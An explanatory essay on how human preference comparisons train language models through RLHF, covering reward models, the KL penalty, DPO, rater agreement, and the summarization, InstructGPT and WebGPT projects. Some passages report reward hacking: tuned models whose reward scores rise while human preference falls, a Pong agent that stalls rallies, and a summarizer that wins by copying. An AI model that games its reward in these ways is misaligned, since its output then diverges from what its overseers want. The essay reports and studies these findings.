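# Human preference comparisons as a training signal for language models, and why the method has been hard to beat

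## How a human comparison becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text such as web pages by assigning a probability to every possibility. This alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, partly on demonstrations, which are answers people write for the model to imitate, and partly on preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then tune the language model to produce answers that score well.

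A rater may spend several minutes checking facts, dislike the tone of one answer and notice a missing step in the other, but the comparison adds only a single bit to the training data, recording which answer the rater preferred. Researchers have tried many times to collect more information from raters by asking for scores, reasons, corrections or marked passages, yet the plain comparison has held up better than one might expect. Following one comparison from start to finish helps explain why.

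### From the rater's screen to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model when to plant garlic. The model draws each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Answer A gives the right season in two sentences, while answer B takes three friendly paragraphs and gets the season wrong. A human rater reads both and picks A.

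Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the usual procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked answers from the models. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, but these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons from each prompt together.

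Developers use different interfaces to collect comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early one from the AI company Anthropic, in which the rater talks with the model, receives two candidate replies and marks a point on an eight-step scale between them. Anthropic's researchers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two replies before training, as others have done since.

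The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers remove its last layer, which produces the next-word probabilities, and put in a new one that produces a single number. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a score, written r. The scores mean nothing at first. Training gives them meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

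P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

For each labelled pair, training computes a loss, a number that is small when the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a high probability:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training then widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. The size of the gradient on the gap equals the probability the reward model gave to the rejected answer winning, which is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B. With a gap of 4, the predicted chance is 98%, and a label that confirms the prediction changes almost nothing. Labels that contradict the reward model change it most, and these include raters' mistakes.

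Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2, but the gap is still 1, so the probability, the loss and the force don't change. Comparisons therefore don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative on the screen, and that every answer shown may be wrong. Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, set zero at the average score of the summaries written by the posts' own authors.

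### Tuning the model against the score

Once the reward model is trained, developers no longer need a person to judge every answer. The language model generates an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT was trained this way on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Each rater's comparison therefore has a small influence on answers to prompts that no rater saw.

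It also means that the language model can find answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard protection is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model being tuned gives to answer y for prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer, the algorithm maximizes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times more probable than it was loses 0.46 points, and tuning will favour it only if the reward model's score makes up for that. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log term is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps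 the answers close to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

They also tested what happens when the penalty is weak by tuning a series of models against one reward model with different values of β and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

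This is the main reason developers want on-policy data, meaning judgements collected on answers from the model being trained or a recent version of it. As tuning changes the way the model writes, old comparisons cover less of what it produces. Stiennon and colleagues found that when both summaries in a pair came from tuned models, their reward models picked the raters' favourite only 62% of the time, partly because two good summaries are harder to tell apart. The remedy is to collect comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and tune again. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important but concedes that the need for it is poorly documented. The age of the answers can also confound experiments that compare kinds of label, since a crude label may outperform an elaborate one only because it was collected on answers from a newer model.

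Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same pairs, using a method called DPO that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For any reward function, the model that best balances reward against drift gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, just as the added 5 did above. The result is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score, and minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to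 the rejected one. The language model generates nothing during training. The pairs are fixed in advance, however, so how on-policy they are depends entirely on how they were collected.

### Why ask for a comparison

The theory for turning comparisons into measurements dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that the same sample of handwriting seems better to the same judge on some days than on others. He treated each impression as a draw from a bell curve centred on the sample's usual standing, and assumed that the judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The closer two samples are in quality, the more evenly the votes split, so the proportion of votes shows how far apart the samples are. In the simplest version, where impressions of every sample vary equally, a 76% majority puts two samples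 one unit apart, where a unit is the standard deviation of a single sample's impressions. This produces a scale without requiring judges to assign scores, though its zero point is arbitrary.

The theory depends on this inconsistency, because a judge who never wavered would reveal only the order of the specimens, not how far apart they are. But inconsistency can also mislead, as Thurstone described in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. If judges waver more over the second of three specimens than over the first, and more still over the third, the gap between the second and third can be 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, even though judges notice each gap 71% of the time. A win rate therefore measures a difference in quality relative to how uncertain people are about it, and that uncertainty can vary from one comparison to another.

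In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version of Thurstone's method that reward models use, which replaces his bell curve with a logistic curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape, but the logistic is easier to compute with. Bradley's later overview, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the method's main uses.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about raters when it is applied to language models. Every answer must have a fixed true value. Each rater must perceive that value plus a personal bias, and choose whichever answer comes out higher. The difference between the biases on two answers must follow a logistic curve with the same spread for every prompt, and Thurstone's three specimens violate this last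 assumption. The data are also far sparser than the original model was designed for. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, 130 models had been through 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In RLHF, a given answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once, so no one observes a 76% majority for the garlic answers. The reward model has to rely on votes about similar answers, using the language model's internal representation of the text to relate them. In the simplest case, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

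Raters are asked to compare answers instead of scoring them from 1 to 5 because people score inconsistently. Scores seem to contain more information than a comparison, since they also show which answer is better. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed that this argument fails for people, who do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Each person scores on their own scale, and that scale drifts. One rater gives the two garlic answers a 5 and a 4, and a stricter one gives them a 3 and a 2. The raters agree about which answer is better, but a model trained on their raw scores gets conflicting data about how good each answer is.

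The evidence came from seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, including estimating the areas of circles, guessing ages from photographs, counting spelling mistakes and rating advertising taglines. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to score single items or to compare pairs. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted errors, or disagreements between workers in the two tasks with no true answer. The later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports a lower error for direct comparison in six of the seven tasks. The difference was large for circles (6% against 17%) and small for spelling (40% against 42%). Scoring did slightly better on the taglines, which slightly weakens the case for comparison here, since judging taglines is the task most like judging a chatbot's prose. Scoring took longer in all seven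 tasks, from a third longer to more than twice as long, though the scoring workers also had to answer for every item separately.

Less noise per label doesn't guarantee that comparing gives better estimates, because each comparison yields only one bit. The researchers analyzed mathematically which method better estimates every item's quality from the same number of labels. The error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as labels accumulate, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of label is and how widely the items differ, not on the size of the dataset. Comparing is better when its noise is low enough, but the bounds are too loose to say exactly how low, and the practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers. When the researchers pooled five workers' answers, comparing gave clearly better estimates of distances between cities, somewhat better estimates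 of the pitch of piano notes, and no better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes. It recovered the correct order more accurately in all three tasks.

### What a comparison leaves out

Those experiments measured how well raters can place items on one scale. Tuning a language model also involves trade-offs between prompts, because a single model has to answer them all and an adjustment that improves one answer can spoil another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that comparisons alone cannot settle such trade-offs. Suppose one model gives the better answer to one prompt and a second model gives the better answer to another. Two developers could agree on which answer is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any training method would give both developers the same model, and it would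 be the wrong model for one of them.

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can answer that noisy choices do carry information about how much better one answer is than another, as Thurstone showed. Whitfill and Slocum reply with an example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the win rates are about the same even though the medical difference matters more. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several finished answers to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum have the stronger argument when training has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another, because the sizes of the differences then matter.

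How much it matters in practice is less clear. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one, on more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. A small test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a person could judge each model as a whole. A version of DPO that used the prices favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real data, the two methods matched raters' choices on new pairs about equally often, at 52% and 51%. The prices helped on pairs that raters had priced highly (57% against 53% when pairs were weighted by price) and hurt on pairs that differed mainly in style (56% against 67%). On a benchmark of win rates against GPT-4, the score rose from 3.8%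 to 5.9%. That is a respectable gain for so little extra rating time, but far less than the theorem might lead one to hope for.

### The noise ceiling

Two numbers come up in nearly every experiment with human labels. Rater agreement is how often two people who judge the same pair choose the same answer. Reward-model accuracy is how often the reward model gives the human's choice the higher score, measured on comparisons kept out of training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied the training data, and 72.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.6% on the choices of raters whose labels the reward model had not trained on. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

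An accuracy of 72% sounds poor until one works out what a perfect reward model would get. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p = 0.84. Each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a reward model that was always right would still contradict the other 16% of single labels. The ceiling is therefore about 84%. On the same assumptions, InstructGPT's reward model was about as reliable as one of its raters.

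The assumptions are generous, particularly the unstated one that all pairs are equally hard. If instead 46% of pairs were so clear that everyone agreed on them and the other 54% were coin tosses, agreement would again be 73%, but no reward model could match more than 73% of labels, and one that scored 72% could barely improve. Agreement of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%. Real pairs surely vary in difficulty, so 84% is best read as an upper limit.

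Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that raters share. If most raters favor the three paragraphs about garlic because they are friendly, they will agree with each other, the reward model will learn the same preference, and both agreement rates will be high. A reward model can also add a bias of its own. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

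### What else a rater could provide

The garlic question can illustrate the alternatives. A rating is a score for a single answer, say 4 out of 5 for answer A. Rating axes split that score by quality, so A might get 5 for correctness and 3 for friendliness, and B the reverse. Preference strength records how much better the chosen answer is, from slightly to significantly. A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong with an answer, such as "this is the wrong season, and the second paragraph repeats the first". An edited response is the model's answer after a person has improved it, for instance answer B with the season corrected and two paragraphs removed. Each of these contains information that is lost when a person only chooses A, and a critique also includes the reasons for the judgment.

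Each richer label also takes rater time that a developer could instead spend on second and third opinions. If single raters are right 84% of the time and err independently, the majority of three is right 93% of the time. The developer could also collect more comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling their number raised reward-model accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. In a setting like theirs, a label that takes twice as long has to beat that figure to be worth collecting, which does not look hard. The label must also be usable in training, and a reward model that outputs one number has no obvious way to use a paragraph of criticism. The experiments differ a good deal in how much of what raters provided was actually used in training. Each should be judged by whether the richer label trained a better model for the same rater time.

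## From robot clips to InstructGPT, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, comparisons went from a way of training simulated robots to the last stage in training InstructGPT. Developers had two alternatives: they could ask people to score what a system did, or they could collect demonstrations and train the system to imitate them. Researchers gave up on scores early, mostly because of practical experience, and the main experiment that tested the choice used no human scores. Imitation performed much worse than comparisons in much larger tests, but nobody tested the two methods with equal amounts of raters' time.

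### Learning a backflip from short clips

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. It needs a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an agent scrambles an egg. A person could watch the agent and assign rewards, but these agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for a person to supervise throughout.

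In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of an agent's behaviour during practice and trained a reward model on those judgements to score the rest. A rater watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. Raters could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that they couldn't compare the two, and the researchers then discarded the pair. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. The reward model scored each moment in a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the two clips' total scores into a probability that a rater would prefer one over the other. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

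Agents trained on about 700 human comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers knew the true reward but hid it from the agents that learned from comparisons. At four seconds each, the comparisons take about 47 minutes. Most raters were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task.

Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human judgements beat a standard agent trained on the game's own score. The standard agent rarely passed another car by luck, so it had little to learn from, whereas raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgements never got beyond the first level. The researchers suspected short clips of that game were too confusing to judge.

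The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward formula existed. They used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour, to train a simulated robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and raters needed a while to understand even very short clips. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips that took longer to judge than this initial delay. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent was still clumsy. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. This is fairly direct evidence for using on-policy data, though the labels in this test came from a program instead of people.

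### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience, people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. They reported no measurements of this, but they did test how the choice affects training. In one version of the experiment, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward by minimizing squared error. Comparisons worked much better than these scores on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

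A program, which the researchers called an oracle, computed both the scores and the comparisons from the true reward without error. Because no person supplied any labels, this result is not evidence that people are better at comparing than at scoring. Comparisons did better even though they contained less information than the exact scores and were no more consistent.

The researchers think comparisons worked better on the robot tasks because rewards there varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. With squared error, a prediction that is off by 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as one that is off by 1, so a few clips with extreme rewards can dominate training. The Bradley-Terry loss limits the influence of any one pair, because the size of its gradient on the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards is a probability and can't exceed 1. The Atari results fit this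 explanation. The researchers had already reduced each Atari reward to little more than its sign, which removed the extreme values, and comparisons had no advantage there.

So the experiment supports using comparisons as a training target, but it doesn't show what developers should ask people for. It also doesn't rule out that scores would do better with a different loss, or if developers first converted them into comparisons, as the oracle in effect did.

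Researchers had already trained agents on human scores by then. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a framework called TAMER in 2009, in which a person watches an agent and scores its actions, and the system learns to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this work used much simpler tasks, which an agent can learn fairly quickly.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the best first-hand account of human scores failing with language models. The project applied the 2017 method to the language model GPT-2, and an early version asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. The researchers ran into both problems described in the previous section. Good raters used different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to convert one rater's numbers into another's, and scores drifted as raters adjusted to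 the changing model's answers.

The third problem was that bad raters were hard to catch. If most honest scores are 7 or 8, someone who enters 7 every time without reading looks like a reasonable rater. Ziegler and colleagues switched to showing raters four answers and asking which was best. A rater who guesses at random on that task matches a trusted rater only a quarter of the time.

They published no figures on any of this, but they did mention that comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute numbers in experiments on artificial tasks. This suggests that error-free scores kept a small advantage there, contrary to the robot result. OpenAI seems to have dropped scores because it was hard in practice to get consistent ones from a changing group of contractors.

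Nathan Lambert, whose textbook the previous section drew on, gave an account similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues on a podcast, Latent Space's *RLHF 201*. He recalled that many people tried having raters score a chat model's answers from 0 to 10 and training a reward model on the scores. That didn't really work, so they tried having raters compare pairs of answers, which did. This is a practitioner's recollection, and Lambert cited no experiment. Neither account shows how much worse scores were, or whether better instructions would have made them work. No matched test, with people both rating and comparing the same answers, appeared until HelpSteer2 in 2024.

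### Summaries that copied

Imitation was a stronger alternative because people had already written enormous amounts of text for models to copy, but Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons to expect it to fall short. First, the loss treats all departures from the human text the same way, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a different synonym. Second, the model learns to reproduce bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Third, the model trains on text written by people but has to continue its own text when it writes, so an early mistake can lead it into kinds of text it never saw in training.

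Ziegler and colleagues tested learning from human comparisons against imitating human-written summaries, using Reddit posts and news articles. For each dataset, they tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 60,000 human judgements and another on the dataset's own summaries, which numbered far more than 60,000. The first copy started from unmodified GPT-2 and never trained on a human summary, so the experiment is an unusually clean test of comparisons alone against imitation alone. The later, better-known projects don't include such a test.

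Three raters voted on each pair of summaries. Summaries from the model tuned on this kind of judgement beat those from the model trained by imitation for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also beat the human-written summaries, for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

The researchers acknowledged that those last figures were misleadingly high, because the winning model had learned to copy. It took 98% of its sentences straight from the source on the news articles, and 71% on Reddit. Its skill was in choosing what to copy, for example by skipping a post's opening greeting. A baseline that took the first three sentences of the text did slightly better than the model, and it also beat the human-written summaries, on 97% of the Reddit posts.

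Raters may have preferred the copying model because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model's were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for the imitating model, which paraphrased freely and often mixed up names.

But accuracy can't explain why they preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some raters were checking mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. The raters' agreement was low as well. Two of them picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Pairs of researchers managed 61%. (These figures aren't comparable with the 73% in the previous section, which is for a choice between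 two.)

The project therefore showed that comparisons could steer a language model very effectively towards whatever the raters were really checking. Ziegler and colleagues thought the problem came partly from the type of label. Each of the four summaries usually had some fault, and raters had to decide whether, say, a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. They suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two raters who disagreed about which fault was worst might still agree that both faults were real.

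### The same task with better raters

OpenAI's next attempt still used comparisons but managed the raters differently. Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, returned to Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons, about as many judgements as before. This time they sent out the work in large batches, which left time to check it. The team trained each rater on examples its own researchers had judged, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the raters who performed worst. Before comparing two summaries, a rater had to write down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

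Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one well-studied set of pairs, and with each other 72% of the time across the training data. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is quite close to the 79% given by the previous section's simple model of rater error, in which raters and researchers are each right 84% of the time and err independently. Even so, the researchers usually paid for one opinion per pair and spent the rest of the budget on more pairs.

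Simple baselines that copied from Reddit posts did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained raters. In these posts, somebody's relationship history can come before their question. In the earlier project, raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary almost every time. Better training may not account for the whole reversal, because Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered out very short human summaries, which tended to be poor. On news articles, their raters still preferred the first three sentences. The researchers read a sample of those judgements, mostly agreed with them, and concluded that the dataset's own summaries were weak.

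Raters compared each model's summaries with the ones that the Reddit posters had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned on comparisons, won 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that had only imitated the posters' summaries won 43%. These figures come from separate comparisons with the human summaries, but if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, they would imply that the small model beats the large one about 67% of the time. A tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Length explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate.

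The raters marked each comparison on a nine-point scale that recorded how confident they were, but the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred. Leaving out the less confident judgements made the reward model worse, so those labels still helped, though less than the confident ones. Raters also scored some summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but the researchers used these scores only to evaluate the finished models.

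The win rates came from an uneven test of preference comparisons against imitation. The tuned models had first learned to imitate the same human summaries, so they benefited from both kinds of data. The posters had written those summaries for their own purposes, without instructions or quality control, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have required a similar amount of rater time for high-quality demonstrations, and said they couldn't afford it.

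### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a fair test because the same group of contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. They also moved from summarization to prompts from OpenAI's customers, most of which called for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yielded more comparisons for the same amount of reading than judging pairs separately. Over 33,000 prompts, that gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. A rater who ranks nine answers reads each one once, whereas making the same 36 comparisons separately would mean reading 72 answers. The saving is smaller than it looks because many of the comparisons follow from others: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what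 36 independent comparisons could carry.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time over those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the training raters did (77.3% against 72.6%), even though they hadn't gone through the same screening.

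More demonstrations would not necessarily have closed the gap. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Against the same demonstration-only model, these versions won 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively. Those collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, which customers seldom asked for. The experiment didn't include a model trained on as many good, relevant demonstrations as the contractors could have written in the time they spent ranking. The 73.4% therefore measures what rankings add to demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. It doesn't show how a developer should divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and rankings.

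The training results suggest that imitation was the wrong objective. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally the signal to stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the raters' opinions of its answers kept improving. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar. When two summaries both came from models tuned on comparisons, an imitation model's probabilities for them were no better than a coin toss at predicting which one raters would prefer.

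Training still began with demonstrations, because a model has to produce reasonable answers before people can usefully rank them. Lambert argued on Latent Space that a human demonstration provides a much stronger signal than a human preference but costs much more, and that training on demonstrations alone can do most of what developers usually need.

### Where comparisons help as models grow

Another possibility was that imitation would catch up as language models got larger. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained each model in two ways, either to reproduce the better item of each pair (imitation) or to give it a higher score, with the same loss that reward models use (preference modelling). They then compared how well the two versions picked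 the better item in new pairs. They counted the imitation model as choosing the text to which it gave the higher probability per word or piece of a word.

Preference modelling was much more accurate than imitation on the three datasets that involved degrees of quality, and its lead tended to widen with model size. These datasets included the Reddit summaries and a test of which continuation of a story makes the most sense. The two methods did about equally well at every model size on the other six datasets, which had only right and wrong answers, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

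The researchers found the first result intuitive. If a developer has eight answers to a question, ranging from dreadful to excellent, a model trained by imitation can learn from only the best one, or learn from all eight and write mediocre answers. A preference model can learn from all 28 pairs. When answers are simply right or wrong, a model that imitates the right ones presumably misses less information.

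In the largest of these experiments, Askell and colleagues took about 500,000 Python functions, had models write new versions, ran the functions' tests and trained on the results. They then generated 100 attempts at each new function and checked how often each method's top choice was correct. Preference modelling did little better than imitation. They noted that a trained judge had done better in other researchers' similar experiment on mathematics problems, which used far less data. They suggested that their own imitation models were unusually strong because they had already been trained on so much Python.

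All of this concerns how well models recognize good answers. Askell and colleagues expected that a better judge would make a better reward for training, roughly in proportion, but they didn't test this by training assistants against these judges. They also found a cheap source of extra comparisons in votes on sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, which already rank answers by quality. Models that first trained on these comparisons needed fewer from paid raters.

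### Judging is easier than writing, up to a point

The usual argument for comparisons is that people can recognize good work they couldn't produce. Few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer. Lambert traced the principle to a 2018 position paper by several of the researchers behind the robot experiments, and considered it the core of the method. Judging work is also quicker than producing it, so a developer gets more labels for the money. And training on people's choices can produce a model that does the task better than they do, as the Reddit summaries showed, whereas training on imitation only rewards matching them.

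The argument depends on raters who can tell which answer is better. In the garlic example from the previous section, both answers are fluent but name different seasons. A rater who has never gardened can still pick one with a click, and if they pick the friendlier one, the training data will contain a comparison that looks exactly like an informed judgement. Asking the same person to write an answer wouldn't supply the missing knowledge, but it would make the gap obvious, since nobody can write down the right season without knowing it or looking it up.

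This happened in milder forms throughout these projects. Christiano and colleagues blamed confusing clips for the failure on Qbert, and the raters of the copied summaries relied on a shortcut. Askell and colleagues had the same problem when they asked crowd workers to chat with pairs of models and pick the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed from there to 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. The votes alone can't show whether they were right, because two equally good models would get the same ratings as two models whose difference the raters couldn't see.

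Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip answers they lacked the expertise to evaluate. That keeps uninformed choices out of the data, but it also leaves the reward model with little human guidance on the questions where users are least able to spot a mistake.

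## WebGPT, 2021: detailed ratings collected and only the final verdict used

InstructGPT's contractors could skip answers they lacked the knowledge to judge. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier OpenAI project, tried to make such answers easier to judge by having the model cite its sources. It asked raters to check each claim against those sources and compare the answers on several axes before saying which was better. The researchers trained the reward model only on that final verdict. WebGPT is therefore the clearest early test of whether extra rating axes are worth collecting, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

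### Answers with references

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model read a text description of its browser and typed commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph based on the quoted passages, citing them by number.

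GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,200 questions, and the researchers trained the model to imitate their demonstrations. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons at about 10 minutes each, for a total of roughly 3,600 hours. The 56 contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data.

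The references made the raters' job easier. Judging whether a technical claim is true can take an expert, even with a search engine, but raters mostly had to read carefully to see whether a quoted passage supported the claim. They didn't have to do their own research. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

### Seven steps to one verdict

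To make the comparisons as unambiguous as possible, Nakano and colleagues gave raters this procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered. Flagging ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the sources the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim for how well the references support it and how relevant it is to the question.
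5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The comparisons in the last two steps used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "equally good" in the middle. For the overall verdict, raters were to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it addressed the core question.

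Suppose the long, friendly garlic answer cites a gardening page that gives a different season. A rater who follows the steps marks that claim as unsupported, rates the answer worse for unsupported information and picks the other answer. The researchers trained the reward model only on the final choice. They merged "much better" with "better", so the training data didn't record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, and they treated a tie as half a win for each answer. That left three possible labels, so ten minutes of careful reading produced at most 1.6 bits of training data.

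Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, if a tie from one rater and a choice from the other count as half an agreement. The rate was about the same in the summarization project and InstructGPT, so the noise ceiling was probably no higher here, despite the elaborate procedure. But these raters were judging long factual answers on almost any topic, and the researchers didn't report how often raters would have agreed without the extra steps.

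### What the verdicts achieved

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. As with the Reddit summaries, training on comparisons had helped the model produce better answers than the people it learned to imitate.

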